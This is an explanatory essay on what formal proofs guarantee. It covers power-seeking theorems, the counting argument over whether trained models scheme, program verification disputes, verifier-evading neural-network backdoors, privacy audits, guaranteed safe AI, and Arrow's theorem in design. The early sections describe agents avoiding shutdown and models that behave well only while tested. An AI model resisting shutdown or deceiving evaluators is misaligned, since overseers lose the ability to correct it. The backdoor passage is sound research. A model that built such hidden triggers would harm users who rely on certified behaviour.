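Exchanging the rewards of A and B turns the first row into the third and the second into the fourth. Every case in which left is best therefore has a partner in which right is best, and the two remaining cases also favour right. The actual numbers don't matter. The argument works because the right branch contains a copy of the left branch, which is a single final state, and something more. If the right branch led to nine final states instead of two, going right would be best in nine out of ten cases.

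Turner and colleagues prove general versions of this result for larger environments, including some with random outcomes. They say that something holds for "most" reward functions if, whenever we take a reward function and shuffle which states get which rewards, at least as many of the resulting versions favour it as oppose it. They define a state's power as roughly the average reward an agent could obtain from that state across many possible reward functions. In the example, if each reward is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1, A has a power of 1/2 and the right branch has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such random numbers.

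Shutdown usually leads to one final state, while an agent that survives can still reach many. The theorems therefore imply that for most reward functions, agents that maximise their average reward over unlimited time avoid shutdown. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, such an agent would tend to avoid the ghosts even if its rewards had nothing to do with the game's normal score.

### From optimal agents to trained ones

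The theorems count all shuffled versions of a reward function equally, but developers don't choose rewards by shuffling. In the table, a developer who wants the agent to shut down can use one of the first two rows. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some versions are more likely than others in practice and that designers usually try to specify a good reward, but they argue that it may be hard to find rewards that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. This is plausible for complicated tasks, but it is a claim about developers' skill and doesn't follow from the theorems.

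Trained agents are also rarely optimal in complex environments. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) drops the assumption of optimality and covers a wide range of decision procedures, as long as changing their settings can redirect them towards other outcomes. For example, an agent might choose the best of a few random options. If it can reach many more outcomes by gaining power, most settings will lead it to do so. This assumes much less about how the agent decides, but the result still counts all settings equally, even though training makes some more likely than others.

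A trained agent may not pursue its training reward at all. In his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner predicts power-seeking only "insofar as" learned policies optimise the reward function they were trained on. In an essay from the same year, *Reward is not the optimization target*, he warns against assuming that they do. An agent rewarded for reaching a coin may learn to move towards coins, or just to move right if the coin was always on the right, and neither means that it is pursuing reward. A theorem about the best way to maximise a reward function doesn't directly apply to such an agent, even if we know exactly which function the developers used.

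Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár tried to take training into account in a 2023 paper. They assumed that the agent learns one of the goals for which its behaviour in training is optimal. Under some simplifying assumptions, they showed that such an agent will probably avoid shutdown in a new situation where it can either shut down or continue. The reason is again symmetry. Training restricts only the rewards of states that the agent encountered, so we can still swap the rewards of states it never reached. The result weakens if training included shutdown and taught the agent to accept it, because we can then no longer freely swap the reward of shutdown with others. Experiments would also have to check the assumptions that the agent has a goal of this form and that training does not favour some compatible goals over others.

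In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) asks how much we can predict about an agent when we know nothing about its goals. He assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and that its utility function is random, meaning that no outcome is more likely than another to have a given utility. If one option gives the agent everything a second option does and more, the agent is more likely to choose the first. If the additions would help the agent whatever its goals, as more money might, it is almost certain to choose the first option. But real choices usually close off some possibilities while opening others, and then it may be impossible to say which option gives more power.

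Suppose there are ten possible outcomes and an agent has two options. The first lets it rule out any one outcome and makes the other nine equally likely. The second lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 25% and leaves each of the others at about 8.3%. If good outcomes are worth 1 and bad ones 0, an agent that likes nine outcomes and hates one prefers the first option, which gives it an expected utility of 1 instead of 0.92. An agent that likes only one outcome prefers the second, which gives it 0.25 instead of 0.11. Tarsney proves that because of cases like this, no complete ranking of options by power can predict what agents with random goals will do.

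Tarsney thinks the theory is more informative about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, since almost any maximiser would want the ability to bring about almost any outcome. It is much less informative about agents in a world like ours, where seeking power is risky and many others compete for it. He also doesn't argue that the goals of real AI agents are random or nearly random. Developers might train an aversion to power-seeking into these agents, and whether that works is an empirical question.

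### Counting the goals that fit good behaviour

According to the counting argument, a capable model that behaves well in training probably has a bad goal. Developers can see how a model behaves in training but not what its goals are. It may behave well because it has the goals they intended, or because it has other goals and is trying to avoid being changed or replaced. Writers on AI risk call the second case scheming. Almost any long-term goal could give a model a reason to scheme, while few goals match what the developers intended. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined this reasoning at length in *Scheming AIs* (2023).

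Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope objected in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks never generalise. A large network can represent a vast number of functions that fit its training data, and most of them give wrong answers on new examples, as in the table of rules at the start of this section. If training were equally likely to pick any of them, networks would hardly ever do well on new examples. They usually do well, so counting the possibilities is a bad guide to what training produces. Belrose and Pope also doubt that a network contains a separate goal that training could select from a list. They think a model's goals are better understood as patterns in its behaviour.

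The safety researcher Evan Hubinger replied that Belrose and Pope should have counted programs or settings of a network's parameters instead of functions. Simple functions then get more weight because many more settings produce them. This weighting can explain why networks generalise, and a counting argument that uses it might still favour scheming. Carlsmith had already put most of his trust in a looser version of the argument, which gives scheming substantial probability because many goals could lead to it and nobody knows which of them training favours.

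The disagreement is easier to see in a formula. If w(g) is the probability that training produces goal g, then

P(bad goal | good behaviour) = (sum of w over bad goals that fit) / (sum of w over all goals that fit)

Suppose 1,000 bad goals and 10 good ones fit the training behaviour. If training is equally likely to produce each goal, the probability of a bad one is 99%. If training is 500 times as likely to produce each good goal as each bad one, that probability falls to 17%. The number of goals is therefore informative only if we also know something about how likely training is to produce each one.

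Belrose and Pope give strong evidence that equal weights are wrong, but the success of neural networks on new examples doesn't show that the weights favour good goals. A scheming model would also do well on new examples that resemble its training data, because it has the same reason to behave well there. Two other considerations conflict, and neither has a measured size. A scheming model has to spend some computation working out how to appear well-behaved, which training might discourage. But a simple bad goal could be easier to learn than the complicated one developers intended.

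Researchers could gather some of the missing evidence by training many copies of a model from different random starting points, putting them in situations where the candidate goals would lead to different actions, and counting how often each action occurs. This would let them estimate the weights for small models with simple goals. It would be harder with the most capable models, because a scheming model that recognised the test would behave as its developers wanted.

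## What does a formal proof guarantee about software in use?

The proofs in the previous section cover every possible task or goal, which makes them hard to apply to any one system. In formal verification, engineers instead prove that one particular program meets its specification. Even with such a proof, the running system can fail because of errors in the specification, in the model of the machine, or in the unverified parts around the verified program.

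### How a program proof works

In *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs* (1979), a set of letters to *Communications of the ACM*, the computer scientist W. D. Maurer describes a short program for sorting 100 numbers. The program starts at position 1 and compares the number there with the next one. If the two are in order, it moves up one position. Otherwise it swaps them and moves back one position, or moves up if it is at position 1. It stops at position 100.

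To prove that the program works, we need two facts. The first is that whenever the program is at position I, the first I numbers are in order. This is true at the start and every step preserves it, so the whole list is in order when the program reaches position 100.

The second fact is that the program stops. Maurer proved this with the quantity 2U − I + 99, where U is the number of pairs anywhere in the list that are in the wrong order. Moving up without a swap raises I by 1, so the quantity falls by 1. A swap lowers U by 1, so the quantity falls by 1 if the program then moves back and by 3 if it moves up. The quantity is never negative while the program runs. Since 100 numbers form 4,950 pairs, the quantity starts at 9,998 at most. The program therefore stops after fewer than 10,000 comparisons.

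A program with a correct proof can still fail if its specification omits a requirement. Suppose the specification for a program that sorts numbers requires only that the final list be in order. A program that replaces every number with zero meets that specification, so the specification must also require the final list to contain the original numbers.

The model of the machine can be wrong too. The proof assumes that for any two numbers, at least one is less than or equal to the other, which is the completeness assumption from the theorems about preferences. Modern processors have a special value, NaN ("not a number"), for results such as 0/0, and any less-than-or-equal comparison with NaN is false. If the list begins with two NaNs and an ordinary number, the program swaps these three values forever.

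The proof does not cover the code that reads the numbers from a disk, the compiler that translates the program for the processor, or the tool that checks the proof.

### The dispute over program verification

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, predicted that program verification was bound to fail. They argued that mathematicians come to trust a theorem by explaining its proof to colleagues, restating it in their own terms and using the result elsewhere, a social process that exposes mistakes. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour theorem stood for eleven years before someone found the flaw. De Millo and colleagues thought nobody would check program proofs this way, because they are dull and can take dozens of pages even for a tiny program.

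They also pointed out that people's requirements are informal while programs are formal, so the step from one to the other must be informal. Real specifications are long and keep changing. The payroll of the French national railway, for example, used more than 3,000 pay rates. Confidence in a proof could make failures worse. The designers of Euclid, a programming language intended for verification, made no special provision for handling errors because they expected every Euclid program to be verified.

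Maurer accepted that there is an informal step. He said that a proof can establish program correctness, which means that a program meets its specification, but not specification correctness, which means that the specification is what users wanted. He expected verified programs to fail like employees who work to rule, for example by posting a cheque for $0.00 because nobody had told them not to. As for unreadable proofs, he noted that nobody reads compiled machine code either. Leslie Lamport, another computer scientist, compared an unverified program to a conjecture and wanted programmers to justify their programs before publishing them.

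Other readers sided with the critics. Richard Hill, who had worked on statistical software for ten years, said that mistakes in specifications cost far more to fix than ordinary bugs. De Millo and colleagues replied to the defenders that there was no objective evidence that verification worked as well as even informal testing. In a later comment on his *Letter to the Editor* (1979), Lamport complained that they had compared a reasonable engineering approach with a view of verification held only by its most naive supporters, though he admitted there had been quite a few of them.

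Proof assistants, programs that check every step of a proof, have since weakened the social argument. Coretto (2026) explains in *Statistical Theory in the Age of Machine-Assisted Mathematics* that a small program called the kernel does the checking and certifies that the conclusion follows from the stated hypotheses. A reader who trusts the kernel can skip the proof, but still has to judge whether the hypotheses are reasonable and whether the formal statement means what its author intended. The social process that De Millo and colleagues described is still necessary for these judgments.

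*The limits of correctness* (Smith, 1985) shifted the argument from the readers of proofs to the world in which software is used. In 1960 an American early-warning system in Greenland mistook the rising moon for a Soviet missile attack. A proof could have shown that the software met its specification, but the software and the specification would both have relied on a model of the world that left out the moon's effect on the radar. A proof relates a program only to its specification, so people have to check the model against the world by other means.

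The philosopher James Fetzer's 1988 article "Program Verification: The Very Idea" distinguished a program as an abstract object, about which we can prove theorems, from a program as something that causes a physical machine to act. Claims about the machine depend on causes, so they need evidence from observation, and no proof can make them certain. Ten computer scientists wrote an angry joint letter in reply. Defenders of verification said that serious researchers had never claimed to prove facts about physical machines, and that the same limit applies to mathematics in every branch of engineering. Like Fetzer, Avra Cohn, who worked on verifying the Viper microprocessor, argued that engineers can verify a description of a chip but not the chip itself.

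Fetzer was right that a proof about a program doesn't prove how the machine running it will behave. But we can't infer from this how often verified programs fail, or whether they fail less often than unverified ones.

### What testing found in verified software

Some of the best evidence concerns CompCert, a C compiler. Xavier Leroy and his colleagues proved that the code it produces behaves as the source program requires. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Xuejun Yang and colleagues tested CompCert and ten other compilers with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers and compared the results. If the results differed, at least one compiler had to be wrong.

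Yang and colleagues found more than 325 previously unknown bugs, including some in every compiler they tried. In CompCert, the bugs that silently produced wrong code were in an unverified part, which prepared the source program for the verified stages. They found no such bug in the verified parts after about six years of processor time. De Millo and colleagues had asked for this kind of objective evidence.

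Another CompCert bug came from the model of one processor, which left out a limit on the size of numbers inside an instruction. CompCert therefore tried to put −44,432 into a 16-bit field, which can hold only numbers from −32,768 to 32,767. A later tool rejected the code, so the mistake did not reach a running program.

In 2017, Pedro Fonseca and colleagues reported finding 16 bugs when they studied three verified distributed systems, in which several computers cooperate to provide a service. Some of the bugs crashed servers or gave users wrong results. Eleven were in the code that connected the verified part to the network, the disk and the operating system, three were in specifications, and two were in verification tools. In one system, a duplicated network message could make the stored data inconsistent because the designers had assumed that messages would never be duplicated.

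Fonseca and colleagues found no bugs in the verified protocols, the rules the computers use to coordinate. They then built a testing kit for the boundary between verified and unverified code that could detect 13 of the 16 bugs. A proof can therefore make testing more efficient by showing testers where errors are still likely.

### Verified neural networks on real hardware

Researchers have also tried to prove that neural networks are robust, usually in the sense that small changes to an image never change how the network classifies it. For an image x₀ and a limit r, the specification is

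for every image x in which no pixel differs from x₀ by more than r, class(x) = class(x₀)

Most verifiers prove properties of a network that computes with exact real numbers. Processors instead use floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of digits, so they round the result of almost every operation.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that an attacker can exploit rounding errors to get around a verifier's guarantee. They darkened an image until a verifier called MIPVerify could only just certify that no permitted change would alter its classification. They then used the verifier to find the permitted image closest to being misclassified, and made random changes of at most 0.0000002 to its pixels, on a scale from 0 to 1, until they had a permitted image that was misclassified because of rounding errors.

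They tried this on 64 images with five ways of running the network on ordinary hardware, and succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases. Against Winograd convolution, a fast method that had the largest rounding errors, the attack succeeded in 32 of 64 cases. The attack only works on images right at the edge of what the verifier can certify, so ordinary users would rarely meet such a case by accident, but the proof was meant to protect against people who search for one.

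In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) studied an attacker who can also design the network. In 32-bit arithmetic, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ equals 0, because the processor rounds 2²⁴ + 1 to 2²⁴. In 64-bit arithmetic it equals 1. A single unit that calculates this sum can make the network behave differently depending on which arithmetic it runs on. Szász and colleagues used such a unit to build a handwritten-digit classifier that was 98.11% accurate in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% accurate in 32-bit.

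Szász and colleagues tested eight verifiers. Some of these allow for rounding in their own calculations, but only to bound the output of the ideal network, and the network in use may produce a different output. All eight missed a backdoor that was active only at a numerical precision the verifier did not use. The verifiers also missed a backdoor that depended on the order in which the processor adds numbers, although the researchers could not trigger it in any of the eight environments they tried. Because of rounding, adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different result, and graphics processors may change the order from one run to the next.

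Engineers can close this gap by changing the system to fit the proof. Jia and Rinard suggest restricting a network to coarse, evenly spaced values so that rounding errors disappear. Szász and colleagues suggest fixing the order and precision of every operation and having the verifier follow them exactly. Either approach would limit the choice of hardware and software and could make the network slower. Even then, the proof would cover only small changes to individual pixels and would not show that the original classification was right.

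### Differential privacy and its audits

Differential privacy limits how much a published result, such as a trained model, can reveal about any one person. An algorithm M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's data and every set A of possible results,

P(M(D) ∈ A) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ A) + δ

The number ε is the privacy loss, and δ is a small allowance for exceptions. If ε is 0.21 and δ is negligible, adding a person's data can make any result at most 1.23 times as likely. Algorithms achieve this by adding random noise in proportion to the sensitivity, which is the greatest effect that one person's data can have.

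*Debugging Differential Privacy* (Tramèr et al., 2022) audited an implementation of a training method called Backpropagation Clipping. Its developers claimed a privacy loss of 0.21 and 98.9% accuracy on handwritten digits, a far better trade-off than earlier methods had achieved. Tramèr and colleagues trained 100,000 models on the standard dataset and another 100,000 on the same data plus one mislabelled image. They guessed that a model had been trained on the image if its loss on that image was below 2.64.

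They guessed "seen" for 4,922 of the models trained with the image and 174 of those trained without it. After allowing for chance, they calculated a lower limit on the privacy loss.

| | Claimed | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy loss ε | 0.21 | more than 2.79 |
| Factor e^ε by which one example can change the odds of a result | 1.23 | more than 16 |
| Correct "seen" guesses per 100,000 models | at most about 340 | 4,922 |

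The figure of 340 already assumes a false-alarm rate well above the observed one. The cause was a programming error. The code divided the sensitivity by the batch size of 4,096, which an earlier step had already accounted for, so the noise was 4,096 times too small. Correcting the noise made the models much less accurate. The proof applied to an algorithm that the code did not implement, so the proof was not at fault.

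An audit like this can refute a privacy claim but can't confirm one, because a better attack might reveal a larger privacy loss. Refuting a claim can take little computing time. Tramèr and colleagues estimate that 1,000 models, or about eight hours on one graphics processor, would have been enough to reject the claimed figure with 99% confidence.

Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, developed an audit that also shows where the error is. They run an algorithm on two datasets that differ in one person's data, and in the second run they reuse the noisy steps' outputs from the first. Any later calculation that still differs must have used private data without protection. The audit also compares the sensitivity declared in the code with the actual sensitivity. The team tested 12 open-source libraries and found 13 violations. They say most privacy errors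 in practice come from how programmers combine the basic noise-adding components rather than from the components themselves, which matches what Fonseca and colleagues found in distributed systems.

### Valid proofs of weaker statements

Mathematicians now face the specification problem too, as AI systems write proofs and proof assistants check them. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its systems had proved that solutions of the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time. It released a paper and a proof in Lean, a widely used proof assistant. *Formalization of the Galerkin Construction for the Two-Dimensional Navier--Stokes Equations in Lean* (2026) notes that this result is about fluids subject to an external force, whereas OpenAI's related result on the Euler equations does not need one. The formal statement makes explicit this condition,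 which a headline might leave out.

In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared parts of the paper with the Lean code. One lemma in the paper bounds the first m derivatives of a certain function in terms of m + 4 derivatives of another. The closest Lean theorem needs m + 5 derivatives, so it proves less. For another bound, the Lean code uses a different formula and argument. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code establishes the main theorem, but they argue that it doesn't show the paper's argument to be right. They don't say that the paper's argument is wrong.

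They demonstrate the problem with a simpler example. A user gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1, and asked for the same proof in Lean. The false proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, while the original expression equals 1. The model returned a valid Lean proof based on the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1). The theorem was true and Lean accepted the proof, but this was no evidence that the user's argument was valid. An AI system that must revise a proof until Lean accepts it has an incentive to replace a faulty argument with a better one.

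Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving ambiguities in mathematical writing is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which no program can solve. Like the results in the previous section, this one concerns a method that must work on every possible text, so it doesn't show that any particular paper is hard to translate. Their direct comparison is stronger evidence about OpenAI's proof.

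A theorem's hypotheses need similar attention. Coretto formalised five classical results in statistics and counted 32 mathematical conditions the proofs needed. Of these, 22 were stated in the original sources and 9 were assumed there without being stated. The remaining one revealed a gap in a standard argument, which applied a law of large numbers to a case the law did not cover. Statisticians already knew how to repair this gap. Libraries of formal proofs can also contain axioms, which the kernel accepts without proof. According to Coretto, the statistical library StatLean has 44 axioms, mostly standard results.

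### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Steve Omohundro and colleagues, presents the most ambitious plan for applying verification to AI. It proposes building AI systems with three components: a world model that describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world, a safety specification that states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification according to the world model. The proof could also establish a limit on the probability of harm.

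This plan addresses Smith's objection by making the world model part of the proof, where people can inspect it. But someone still has to show that the model is accurate enough. Suppose a proof limits the probability of harm to one in a million if the model is right, and there is a 1% chance that the model is wrong in a way that matters. The proof gives no protection if the model is wrong in that way, so lowering the limit to one in a billion would hardly change the overall risk.

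Critics doubt that people can build adequate world models for the most serious risks. In a 2024 essay on the limits of formal verification for AI safety, Andrew Dickson argued that nobody has complete enough models of systems such as the human body, or enough data about their current state, to prove that an action is safe. A chatbot presents a similar problem because its effects depend on what millions of people do with its answers. The specification is also difficult to write, because "cause no harm" would need a mathematical definition.

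Supporters reply that a world model can allow for a wide range of possibilities rather than predict exactly what will happen, as long as the proof holds for all of them. Engineers can also monitor the system and switch to a simpler, safer controller when observations fall outside that range. If the verifier can check each plan that a large neural network proposes, it doesn't have to analyse the inside of the network. These are good answers for tasks such as balancing an electricity grid, where engineers already have useful models and can define failure. They are less convincing for a general-purpose assistant. A model broad enough to include everything people might do would probably make it impossible to prove that any useful answer is safe, and monitoring helps only if there is time to react.

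Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has funded work on this approach since 2024. AI has also made proofs much cheaper. In 1979, Maurer offered to verify a two-page cheque-printing program for about $10,000. In *AutoAssumption*, Sadalski, Guo and colleagues (2026) used language models to write Lean proofs for 89 algorithms that make language models faster or smaller. One of these is speculative sampling, in which a small model proposes several tokens and a large model accepts or replaces them. The proof shows that this method produces any given text with exactly the same probability as the large model alone. Sadalski and colleagues also proved this kind of exactness for eight published algorithms, five of which had been claimed to be exact without proof.

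These proofs cover precise properties of components. Sadalski and colleagues connect each proof to the code by checking that every line of the program's logic has a counterpart in a written proof. A language model then translates the written proof into Lean. The check makes omissions less likely, but it doesn't prove that each counterpart accurately represents the code. The researchers measure speed and accuracy separately, with benchmarks. A proof that speculative sampling reproduces the large model's probabilities applies equally to a model that gives dangerous advice. There is still no public example of a proof that a general-purpose AI system will behave safely in the world.

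## What have critics of formalism in design and engineering argued?

Critics of program verification doubted that a proof could show whether software would work in use. Designers of machines, buildings and public policy have had similar arguments about formal methods. Critics there object to formalism, by which they mean treating a formal description as if it settled questions about practice. In one long dispute, mechanical engineers argued over a theorem about voting.

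### Arrow's theorem

Suppose three engineers rank three designs.

| Engineer | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Engineers 1 and 3 prefer design A to B, engineers 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and engineers 2 and 3 prefer C to A. By majority vote, A therefore beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Each engineer's preferences are transitive but the group's are cyclic, so whichever design the group picks, two of the three engineers prefer the same alternative to it.

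In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow published a proof that this kind of trouble is not limited to majority voting. If there are at least three options and at least two voters, no rule that uses only the voters' rankings can meet all of these conditions:

- The rule gives a complete and transitive group ranking for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- If every voter prefers one option to another, so does the group.
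- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how the voters rank those two. This condition is called independence of irrelevant alternatives.
- No voter is a dictator, whose preferences always become the group's.

The Borda count, for example, violates independence. With three options, each voter gives 2 points to the best, 1 to the next and 0 to the worst. If three engineers rank the designs A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A, then B wins with 7 points to A's 6. Suppose the two engineers then decide that C is worse than A and rank the designs B, A, C. Now A wins with 8 points to B's 7, although nobody has changed their mind about whether A is better than B.

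### Hazelrigg's case against common design methods

George Hazelrigg, an engineer at the US National Science Foundation, applied Arrow's theorem to design in a 1996 paper. He argued that customers as a group generally have no consistent preferences for a product to satisfy. This was an objection to popular methods such as quality function deployment (QFD), which turns customers' wishes into technical targets. Two years later, in *A Framework for Decision-Based Engineering Design*, he proposed that designers instead predict the costs, demand and other consequences of each design, combine them into a single utility, and choose the design with the highest expected utility. He concluded that the axioms behind this approach rule out QFD. In 1999 he went further and called von Neumann-Morgenstern utility the only valid measure of a design's performance, which would make nearly all methods in common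 use wrong.

In *Continuous Improvement Processes*, Hazelrigg (2007) illustrated the danger with three engineers who vote on changes to a product, one change at a time. The following rankings are a smaller version of his example.

| Engineer | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Two changes | One change | No changes | Three changes |
| 2 | One change | No changes | Three changes | Two changes |
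| 3 | No changes | Three changes | Two changes | One change |

Each of the three changes passes by two votes to one, yet all three engineers prefer the original product to the final one. The result can also depend on the order of proposals. In Hazelrigg's version, the team ends up with a different product if one engineer drops a pencil and a colleague speaks first.

Hazelrigg overstated Arrow's theorem when he wrote that it means no selection process can prevent these problems. The theorem shows that every rule must violate at least one condition for some rankings, but a team can choose which condition to give up, and it can keep the one about unanimous preferences. He also suggested two remedies that work in this example. If the engineers apply the Borda count to the four possible products, the one with no changes wins with 6 points and the one with all three changes comes last with 3. They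 could instead accept a change only if the group prefers the result to both the current product and the original. They would then stop after one change.

His most drastic suggestion was to let one person, a "dictator", make all the decisions. But the philosopher Maarten Franssen argued in 2005 that Arrow's theorem also applies to one engineer who ranks designs by several criteria, since the criteria take the place of the voters. If so, a dictator who knows only how the designs rank on cost, weight and reliability faces the same problem as a committee. The dictator can avoid it by also judging how much each difference matters, but so can a team whose members agree on a common measure, such as profit.

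Other engineers doubted that Arrow's theorem applies to design criteria at all. Michael Scott and Erik Antonsson pointed out in 1999 that for nearly every engineering requirement, less is better, more is better, or closer to a target is better, whereas voters can have any preferences. Gaertner (2018), in *Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem*, answers with four designs, a to d, of increasing power. By weight the order is a, b, c, d, by power-to-weight ratio it is c, b, d, a, and by cost it is d, a, b, c. Two of the three criteria favour a over b, two favour b over d, and two favour d over a, so ordinary criteria can produce a cycle. Scott and Antonsson's better argument is that engineers usually know how large the differences between designs are, and Arrow's theorem covers only rules that ignore this information. For example, a sensible engineer takes into account that one design is only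 slightly heavier than another but costs half as much.

### Pugh's matrix

One method that Hazelrigg rejected came from the British engineer Stuart Pugh, who intended it for the early stages of design. Frey, Herder and colleagues (2008) describe it in *The Pugh Controlled Convergence method*. A team draws a matrix with a column for each design concept and a row for each criterion. It picks a strong concept, often the market leader, as the standard of comparison, or datum. For each cell, the team discusses whether the concept is better than the datum (+), worse (−) or about the same (S). If members still disagree after discussion, the team enters an S and looks for more information. It then drops weak concepts, tries to combine the strengths of others, and repeats the process with a new datum.

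A team that designed a gyroscope in the 1980s began by comparing 15 concepts against 18 criteria in a matrix. It then created a new version of concept 12 to correct one of its weaknesses. The team repeated the comparison twice and chose the new version, which was not among the original 15 concepts.

Nicholson and Collopy (2019), in *Pugh Controlled Convergence and Social Choice Theory*, use a comparison of three microwave ovens to show that the choice of datum can determine the result.

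| Design | Power | Cost | Volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Second | Best | Worst |
| B | Best | Worst | Second |
| C | Worst | Second | Best |

If A is the datum, B is better than A on two criteria and worse on one, while C is better on one and worse on two, so B looks best. If B is the datum, C looks best, and if C is the datum, A looks best. This is the same cycle as in the engineers' vote.

Nicholson and Collopy measured how often such problems occur by running the ranking step on every possible set of orderings for small numbers of designs and criteria. With four designs and five criteria, 38% of cases produced a cycle or an incorrect choice. This percentage counts all orderings equally, like the theorems about all possible goals, so it isn't the failure rate of real projects. The standard for an incorrect choice is also debatable. In one of their examples, A beats B on power and cost,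 B beats A on volume, and C is worse than B on everything. With C as the datum, the matrix favours B, which they count as an error because A beats B on two of the three criteria. But A and B tie under the Borda count, which Hazelrigg recommends.

### The exchange of 2010

After Frey and his colleagues defended Pugh's method with a computer simulation, Hazelrigg responded in a journal letter, *The Pugh controlled convergence method* (2010). He argued that engineers who use the method's matrix are voting, both when they agree on the symbols and when they add them up, and that Arrow's theorem therefore invalidates the method. He also gave an invented example in which the matrix led to a bad design, and told readers to check papers of this kind by deriving the results themselves.

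Frey and his colleagues replied in the same issue that the matrix is not a vote. They had shown a sample of political scientists and sociologists a video of Pugh leading a session, and most said that the engineers were not voting. The discussion lets a person with relevant knowledge persuade the others, and the lead engineer remains responsible for the decision, whatever the matrix totals. This answers Hazelrigg's description, but Arrow's theorem does not require ballots. It covers any fixed procedure that turns individual rankings into a group ranking. That excludes a discussion that changes people's minds but includes always choosing the concept with the best total, which is the rule the simulation of Pugh's method used for its final choice.

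Frey and colleagues argued mainly that Hazelrigg's theory starts from a fixed list of alternatives, whereas Pugh's method helps engineers think of new ones. In their simulation, when the experts made no errors, Pugh's method without any new concepts earned about 5% less than choosing the design with the highest estimated profit. When teams could combine concepts between Pugh matrices, the chosen design was on average better than the best one on the original list, even if the experts' errors were as large as the differences between designs. However, each simulated hybrid took the better of its two parents' scores on every criterion, which rarely happens with real hybrids. The profit-based method also had to choose once from the original list, and Frey and colleagues acknowledge that engineers could add rounds of invention to an expected-utility method as well. The simulation is therefore stronger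 evidence for inventing new concepts than for using Pugh's matrix.

The reply also objected that the counterexamples were invented. Frey and his colleagues compared them to optical illusions, which can fool anyone but give people no reason to stop trusting their eyes. They asked for documented cases of experienced engineers who chose badly because of these paradoxes. An invented example can refute the claim that a method never fails, but it can't show how often the method fails. If three engineers rank three designs at random, about 6% of the possible combinations (12 of 216) give a cycle. The proportion rises with more designs, but real engineers don't rank at random, because they respond to the same facts. *Do design decisions depend on “dictators”?* (Broniatowski, 2018) reports simulations in which even a little shared structure in people's preferences made irrational group results much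 rarer, and slightly more structure kept them at 5% or below.

The last major point was the time it would take to compare every pair of concepts on every criterion, as Donald Saari and Katri Sieberg had proposed. The gyroscope team's first matrix required 14 × 18 = 252 comparisons, which take about one working day at two minutes each. Comparing all 105 pairs of concepts on 18 criteria would take 1,890 comparisons, or 63 hours, which Frey and his colleagues described as almost two weeks of all-day meetings.

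This estimate is too high if each criterion puts the concepts in a consistent order. Dym, Wood and Scott (2002) showed in *Rank Ordering Engineering Designs* that comparing all pairs gives the same result as the Borda count, which needs only a ranking on each criterion. A team can build each ranking by adding one concept at a time, comparing it with the middle of the list, then with the middle of the remaining half, and so on. For 15 concepts, this takes at most 45 comparisons per criterion, or 810 in total, which is 27 hours. That is still more than three times as long as the first matrix takes, so the objection is weaker but still holds. Pugh's method usually needs more matrices after the first, though these are smaller.

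### Who has to prove what?

Frey and his colleagues held that the burden of proof lies mainly on critics of a widely used method. They argued that firms with weaker practices tend to copy better ones or go out of business, so widely used methods have probably passed a kind of selection. They cited jet engines, whose manufacturers used the design methods of the time to increase thrust fivefold and reliability about a hundredfold between 1960 and 2000.

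This evidence is weak for any particular method. Better materials, faster computers and more testing also improved jet engines, and a firm with excellent engineers can survive with a poor way of choosing concepts. In *My method is better!*, the editorial that introduced the exchange, Reich (2010) notes that advocates of popular methods treat their spread as proof of success, which it need not be. Pugh's method was not even very widely used. Frey and colleagues cite a survey of 106 experienced engineers in which just over 15% had used it at work, and a Finnish survey found that about 2% of firms used it.

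Asking for evidence before telling a firm to replace a method that seems to work is reasonable, because the change has costs and may have side effects. But people who recommend Pugh's method to new users need evidence too. Hazelrigg's position has a similar problem. According to the reply, he thought the effect of design methods on the quality of designs was unknowable. If so, he could not know whether his 2007 claim that continuous improvement often makes products worse was true.

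Reich concluded that neither side had convinced the other. He cited a suggestion that one side was concerned with coherence (whether decisions obey the axioms) and the other with correspondence (whether the designs turn out well). A method can have either property without the other. Frey and his colleagues proposed trials in which experienced teams would use different methods on the same realistic problems, and the journal invited papers on benchmark problems for such trials. Nine years later, Nicholson and Collopy accepted that repeating the matrix and creating new concepts have merits, but they still counted possible orderings rather than observing teams.

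### Problems without a fixed statement

The objection that designers don't start from a fixed list of options is much older than this dispute. In "Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning" (1973), Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber, who taught design and city planning at Berkeley, distinguished "tame" problems from "wicked" ones. A tame problem, such as finding checkmate in five moves, is clearly stated and has a test for a correct answer. A wicked problem has no definitive formulation. Planners who attribute poverty to a weak economy will try to create jobs, while those who attribute it to a lack of skills will try to improve education, so the choice of explanation largely determines the solution. Wicked problems also have no complete list of possible solutions, and planners can't experiment freely, because the effects of building something like a motorway are hard to undo.

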